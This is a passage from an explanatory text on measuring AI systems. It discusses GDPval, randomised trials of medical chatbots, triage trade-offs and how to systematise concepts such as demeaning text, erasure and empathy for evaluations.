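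The graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. They were judging style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy, so some disagreement probably reflects different ideas of good work. GDPval essentially defines quality as what experienced people in the occupation prefer. That standard is reasonable for work that colleagues will use, but weaker for work meant for someone else. For example, a nurse can judge whether a leaflet is medically sound, but finding out whether patients understand it requires testing it with patients.

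The tasks were also clearer than real assignments often are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A company whose clients send vague requests should define the capability to include clarifying them.

A model that produces good work quickly may still save little time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time when a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

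$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the checking time, $H$ the time a person needs for the task, and $w$ the probability that the model's work is good enough. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took a few minutes and had a $w$ of 0.39, so the procedure would take about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was roughly 90 times as fast as a person, but the procedure was only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the procedure would have taken longer than a person working without the model. These are estimates from a formula, and measuring the actual benefit would require observing people at work.

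The choice of experts also determines whose needs the benchmark covers. GDPval covers the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the largest sectors of the US economy. That selection fits its aim of measuring economically valuable work, but it would be a poor basis for a general definition of usefulness because it leaves out most of what people do with ChatGPT outside work, such as understanding a symptom or translating a letter for a relative.

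### Medical advice in the hands of patients

A randomised trial at Oxford compared models' medical knowledge with what people could do with it. Andrew Bean and his colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the correct condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was no better than the control group.

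A simple calculation shows how such a large gap can arise. The person has to give the model the important facts, the model has to interpret them correctly, and the person has to recognise and accept the right answer. Suppose the model succeeds 95 percent of the time, but each of the person's steps succeeds only 60 percent of the time when the previous step has gone well:

$$0.60 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.34$$

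A model that never made a mistake would raise the result to only 0.36. Improving each of the person's steps to 80 percent would raise it to 0.61. The numbers for the person's steps are invented, but they show why a better diagnostic score may help patients very little.

The trial does not show that the models lacked medical knowledge. But "medical capability" can mean what a model can do alone or what a person can do with its help. It helps to distinguish three abilities:

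| What "medical capability" means | Suitable test | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing from a complete description | Cases written by doctors | A doctor who can supply the facts |
| Drawing out the important facts | Conversations that begin with a vague complaint | A clinic that uses a chatbot for first contact |
| Helping people make better decisions | A randomised trial with a control group | A health service that offers a chatbot to the public |

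Hua and colleagues tested how models draw out facts from patients. They wrote four cases that began with short, misspelt messages, including one from a patient with diabetes who suspected food poisoning. They gave the cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home treatment before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were given a general instruction to ask about urgent signs first, the number of such replies fell to zero.

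Even with the instruction, however, the models did not always ask the right questions. In the diabetes case, only one of the three initially asked about chronic illness or medication when given the instruction, and none did without it. The study demonstrates a way to test this ability, but it does not give reliable failure rates because each case was run only once per condition and no real patients took part.

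*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is a later trial with people preparing for real appointments. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it compared different instructions for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had minimal instructions, while the others guided people through a structured conversation about their symptoms, what to expect and what to ask the doctor. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 adults.

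After the structured conversations, 73.8 percent of survey respondents felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent in the control group. Doctors who did not know which chatbot they were reading rated 67.2 percent of the structured conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6 percent of the others. Both groups used the same model, so the difference came from how it conducted the conversation. This supports including the instructions as well as the model in a definition of medical capability for patients.

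Feeling prepared may not lead to a better appointment. Two weeks later, only 59 respondents had seen a doctor. Among these, 71.7 percent of the structured group and 69.2 percent of the control group had raised the topics they prepared, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people but analysed only the 802 who had a suitable conversation, so people who found the chatbots useful may be overrepresented. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether using one is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

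Patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues conclude that perceived helpfulness and clinical quality are independent, but they tested only whether the correlation was stronger than 0.3, so a weaker one could still exist. Even so, neither group's ratings are a good substitute for the other's. When the two groups disagree, whose judgment to trust depends on the subject. Doctors are better placed to judge whether chest pain needs urgent attention, while patients know whether they understood the advice and could afford to follow it.

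### People who never use the model

None of these trials measured the effects on people other than the user. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on when to seek care, cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have treated at home. Too little urgency mainly endangers the user, while too much may also make other patients wait longer.

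Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 50 of them have an emergency. A cautious version sends 48 of the 50 to hospital, along with 300 people who don't need to go. A less cautious version sends 40 of the 50, along with 60 who don't need to go. The cautious version catches eight more emergencies but causes 240 more unnecessary visits, or 30 for each additional emergency caught. Researchers could estimate these numbers in a trial and use hospital records to measure how much longer other patients wait. Whether 30 unnecessary visits is acceptable depends on how much weight each group's interests should have.

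Users would probably prefer the cautious version, especially if they don't pay for the visit. Asking only users would settle the question in their favour without justifying that choice. Feedback may not even represent all users. One of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees noted that it leaned heavily towards business customers. A public health service responsible for all patients has a better claim to set the balance than a company that benefits from people using its chatbot. The service would still need to consult people who don't use chatbots, because conversation records don't include them.

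Similarly, a hiring tool matters most to applicants, who never use it. To find out whether it rejects good candidates, a company would have to interview or hire some of the applicants the tool ranks lowest.

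## Writing an explicit definition

Interviews, usage records and trials can show what people need from a model, but someone has to turn these findings into a definition that others can apply. Benchmark makers often leave much of this work to their annotators. The crowdworkers who wrote StereoSet's items had only a brief definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one.

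### From a broad idea to a number

The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, wanted their colleagues to separate disputes about what a concept means from problems with measuring it. Wallach and colleagues adapted their scheme to AI. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which specifies the observable things that count.
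- The measurement instruments are the tools that apply the definition, such as annotation rules, classifiers and formulas for combining scores.
- The measurements are the numbers these tools produce.

Systematisation turns the background concept into an explicit definition. It comes before operationalisation, and researchers have to check the validity of both the definition and the instruments.

### Text that demeans social groups

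Suppose a company wants to know how much its chatbot demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and everything that anyone might call demeaning. In their main example, Wallach and colleagues first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then choose a definition under which text is demeaning if it associates a group with something dehumanising or offensive, or otherwise threatens people's security or dignity.

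Two careful readers could still disagree about what threatens someone's dignity, so the definition also has to name things they can find in a text. Wallach and colleagues use linguistic patterns from earlier research. These include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and calling for a group to be treated like animals. In this example, the indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in a reply. The definition also needs a rule for combining the indicators, and here the company adds them up.

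Under this simple rule, a reply that calls workers over 40 "rusty machines" and later "a disease" scores 2, while a reply that recommends keeping disabled people in cages scores 1. Few people would agree that the first reply is twice as demeaning. The company could give the patterns different weights, or describe its score as a count of demeaning remarks and not a measure of how bad they are. Totals also grow with the number of replies, so comparing two chatbots requires the same number of replies from each or an average per reply.

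The company writes annotation rules only at this point, and they depend partly on who will use them. Sociolinguists are good at recognising patterns, members of the groups know from experience how remarks come across, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The rules should define each pattern and give examples and counterexamples. "My grandmother is as strong as an ox" could be a counterexample, because it compares one woman with an animal to praise her. A pilot study can then show where the rules are unclear.

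The company also has to decide whether to sample replies from ordinary use or replies to hostile prompts, which it would need if it wants to build safeguards. A chatbot that isn't on sale yet has no replies from ordinary use. The company can't simply reuse messages that people sent to another chatbot, because what people write depends on the answers they just got. It could simulate users, but it would have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

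### Finding mistakes before building the instrument

A colleague who reads the list of patterns might notice that it leaves out common slurs. Someone with a disability might add that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational" for ordinary things like going to work, which can be demeaning.

Checks on the annotators would probably not reveal either omission. Suppose a sample contains 30 demeaning remarks, including 10 slurs and 5 remarks that call disabled people inspirational. Annotators who follow the rules perfectly will find the other 15 and agree with one another completely. Their agreement would show that the rules are clear, but the company would have missed half of the remarks it wanted to count.

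A definition can reasonably omit a remark that may belong under a related concept. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as separate harms. Stereotyping treats a characteristic as a mark of real membership of a group, as in "Gay men are not very masculine". Demeaning text sets a group apart and diminishes it without making that claim. Erasure ignores differences that matter, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists. Corvi and colleagues count glorifying disabled people as stereotyping. A company that uses their definitions could therefore leave "inspirational" out of its demeaning score, as long as it measures stereotyping separately.

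### Who gets to object

When researchers go straight from a broad idea to an instrument, many of their choices are visible only in the classifier or the scoring code. A disability organisation may have no one who can examine a classifier, but its members can read a written list of patterns and point out what is missing. Wallach and colleagues see this as a major advantage of writing the definition separately. Domain experts can also object before the company pays for any annotation.

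Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues tried this with Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (2026). In six two-hour workshops in New York, 23 people described their experiences of erasure, sorted example sentences, then criticised the written definition and its 12 patterns. They largely agreed with the definition but found gaps. Several participants counted it as erasure when people fail to credit a minority for its cultural contributions. One gave the example of companies selling the Chinese game mahjong as their own creation.

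Another gap is that the definition classifies only individual statements. A single love story about a man and a woman erases nobody, but one participant argued that a system that writes only such couples, even after 100 requests, does erase other people. Scoring each story separately would miss this, because every story would score zero. To detect the problem, an evaluator needs an indicator for the whole set, such as the share of stories about same-sex couples.

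The participants' objections did not settle the definition. Some participants considered labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" a form of erasure because they let people dismiss a speaker without listening. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these labels refer to political positions, not marginalised groups, so someone still has to decide whether they count as erasure. The participants leaned liberal, and a different group might have raised other objections. People also tended to say that the written definition looked reasonable once they had seen it, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend first asking people for their own understanding and then asking directly what the definition leaves out. The researchers did not build an instrument, so it is unknown whether the revisions would improve the measurements.

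Communities can also write the definition themselves. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), 27 people discussed how AI-generated images should show objects from their cultures. Some were blind or low-vision people in the UK, and the others were from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The researchers turned each discussion into a short list of yes/no criteria. For example, an acceptable picture of a guide cane has white sections and does not look like a wooden walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people.

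Some criteria were based on preferences that nobody could have looked up. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for writing and reading braille, come with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard. A picture showing either keyboard is accurate, but the blind participants preferred pictures of the braille keyboard because it reflects a culture of touch and supports their campaign for accessible technology.

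Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the criteria to 50 new images of each object. For the notetaker, it agreed with a researcher on 82 percent of the images. But the researcher had accepted only 8 percent of them, so rejecting every image would have produced 92 percent agreement. For five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have matched the researcher at least as well as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's poor performance is no reason to discard the definition, because a better judge, human or machine, could apply the same criteria.

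### Is it worth the trouble?

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections from other researchers. One is that evaluating AI isn't social science, so social science methods are irrelevant. They reply that people use AI systems widely and for subjective tasks, which makes many of the concepts that evaluations measure inseparable from people and society.

Their example of regurgitation, in which a model reproduces parts of its training data, is perhaps a better answer because it sounds purely technical. But an evaluator still has to decide how long a copied passage must be to count, whether a translation counts, and whether to include everything the model copies or only what an attacker could extract efficiently. These choices can affect disputes about copyright and privacy.

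Other researchers object to the effort the scheme takes. Wallach and colleagues reply that it doesn't require anyone to consult social scientists or affected people, though consulting them is probably wise when much depends on the results. The scheme also shows that the time to consult them is while writing the definition and while checking validity. Researchers who already think about their assumptions should find it easy to write them down, and may discover some they had overlooked. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the whole field to work this way will take a lot of effort, but they think any real improvement would.

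The reply about effort is only partly convincing. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that researchers have little guidance on what a systematised concept should contain, whom to involve or how much detail to include, so even a careful team may not know when it has finished. The paper proposes a template for unfairness with three parts: the harm or benefit, the factors that should decide who receives it, and the factors that should not. For a hiring tool, the harm could be rejection, which should depend on skill and not on age.

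Writing a definition is also less orderly than the four levels suggest. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) cites studies in which practitioners revised their criteria several times after seeing how they applied to actual outputs. A team should expect to write several drafts.

### Letting a language model write the first draft

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether language models could reduce the cost by drafting definitions. They devised a standard format, the concept spec, which consists of patterns with slots to fill in. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is a text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* toward it. The words in italics are slots, and each has a list of possible values:

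| Slot | Values |
|---|---|
| Target group | Race or ethnicity, religion, nationality or migration status, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, age, caste or class |
| Hate expression | Slur, negative stereotype, dehumanisation, demonisation |

"Migrants are a plague" fits the pattern, with migration status as the target group and dehumanisation as the kind of expression. "Locusts are a crop plague" does not fit, because it has no target group. With nine groups and four kinds of expression, the pattern covers 36 combinations. A concept spec also defines its key terms and names the theories behind each pattern, so readers can check where the pattern came from.

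The team used OpenAI's o3 model to draft definitions in two ways. In the direct method, a single prompt explained systematisation, the required format and the criteria for a good definition. The multi-agent method imitated how researchers work. One copy of the model wrote a literature report. Others played a panel of experts, such as a human rights lawyer and a content moderator, who proposed patterns over several rounds while the panel's moderator combined them. One copy then drafted the definition and another criticised it until they had a final version.

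The researchers compared these drafts with definitions from published papers, which they converted to the same format by hand. They made this comparison for two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (roughly, how much empathy an AI system shows in conversation). One expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring all three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The direct method left no record of how it reached its definition, so it has no scores for the last three criteria.

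| | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: direct | Hate: published | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: direct | Empathy: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ease of turning it into an instrument | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Traceable sources and decisions | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
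| Relevance to those concerned | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. The scoring was strict, because several unresolved vague or inconsistent definitions were enough for a 1, but the faults would still cause trouble for annotators. The multi-agent draft put non-binary people under both gender and gender identity. It also listed language as a protected characteristic but not as a value for target groups, so annotators would have nowhere to record abuse of people for the language they speak. One definition of empathy relied on searching for phrases such as "here for you" and the word "understand" to detect emotional support, but this search would also match "I don't understand your question".

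For empathy, the direct draft scored 4 for clarity, while the draft from the more elaborate multi-agent method scored 1. The same expert gave both scores, so the gap cannot be due to one expert being stricter than another. Differences in strictness could explain why the direct method scored higher on empathy than on hate, because a different expert scored each concept. The published definitions' low scores are not good evidence that they are worse than the drafts, because they were not written for this format.

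The multi-agent method's main advantage was its record of how it arrived at each pattern. But each log of the simulated discussion was more than 100 pages long, and the experts could not check it in detail. Both experts co-wrote the paper. They had not helped produce the definitions, but they could often recognise which method had produced each one. Agarwal and colleagues regard the scores as a guide to strengths and weaknesses, not as proof that the definitions are valid.

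### How much the drafts differ

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much one definition reveals about another. GPT-5.4 labelled the same texts under every definition, using 2,000 social media posts for hate and 764 conversation samples for empathy. A statistical model then used the labels from one definition to predict those from another. The score, which they call information recoverability, is

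$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}}{H}$$

Here $H$ (entropy) is the uncertainty about a label before the prediction, and CE (cross-entropy) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a label applies to half the posts, $H$ is 1 bit, and a prediction that leaves 0.6 bits scores 0.4. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the other definition's labels did not help.

| Definition used to predict | Definition predicted | Hate-based rhetoric | Digital empathy |
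|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | Direct | 0.505 | 0.277 |
| Direct | Multi-agent | 0.391 | 0.317 |
| Published | Direct | 0.432 | 0.124 |
| Direct | Published | 0.345 | 0.162 |
| Multi-agent | Published | 0.358 | 0.172 |
| Published | Multi-agent | 0.372 | 0.138 |

For hate-based rhetoric, the other two definitions predict the direct draft better than it predicts them. This suggests that the direct draft makes coarser distinctions, just as you can tell a person's country from their city but not the reverse. For empathy, the published definition has little in common with either draft, because it rates empathy on scales while the drafts sort replies into categories.

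Even the best prediction removed only about half of the uncertainty, and some of the rest is probably labelling noise. When another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled the same texts, its agreement with GPT-5.4 was moderate to fairly good for hate (a kappa of 0.59 to 0.68) and lower for empathy (0.40 to 0.48). Still, a company that accepts the first draft it gets could count rather different things from one that used another method.

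Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether AI drafts improve annotations or save practitioners time. They describe the drafts as starting points for human revision and warn that a simulated panel is no substitute for real experts or affected communities. Johnson and colleagues showed why when they had GPT-4o write its own criteria for each object. Its criteria required a braille notetaker to have a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, were much closer to the community's. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing a model's draft to a few community members first and running full workshops if they find serious errors.

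### When one definition cannot serve everyone

Consultation can also reveal disagreement. Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed about a third of the images they discussed. When they disagreed strongly about a criterion, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, the researchers left it out. This kept the lists short and usable, but the researchers acknowledge that it can favour dominant views. For example, a feature that matters greatly to two people in a group of ten will be left off the list if the others object to it.

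A designer can instead narrow the name of the score until it covers no more than the definition does. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers the template "the amount of a concept in a population of instances". "Demeaning text" then becomes "the average number of dehumanising remarks about women, people over 40 and people with disabilities per 1,000 replies to ordinary users". This is accurate but clumsy, and readers will be tempted to shorten it. A narrower name also doesn't help groups outside the definition. Wallach and colleagues warn that choosing some groups gives the others lower priority, which may reinforce existing inequities.

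Separate scores for each group and pattern let readers focus on the ones they care about, but they require much more data. Suppose 1,000 replies contain 20 demeaning remarks. Dividing these among three groups and four patterns leaves an average of fewer than two remarks per score, too few to compare chatbots. Averaging 20 per score would take about 12,000 replies.

If the dispute is about what should count, the designer can publish results under several definitions. Suppose chatbot A makes 12 demeaning remarks and chatbot B makes 15 when the word "inspirational" doesn't count as demeaning. When it does count, A makes 22 and B makes 17. A charity for disabled people that considers the word demeaning should choose B. If B had done better under both definitions, the charity could have chosen it without settling the dispute.

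This approach requires writing and testing two sets of annotation rules. It also lets A's developer advertise only the 12. The designer can make this harder by publishing the scores only as a pair and by stating, before testing any chatbots, which definition suits which kind of buyer.
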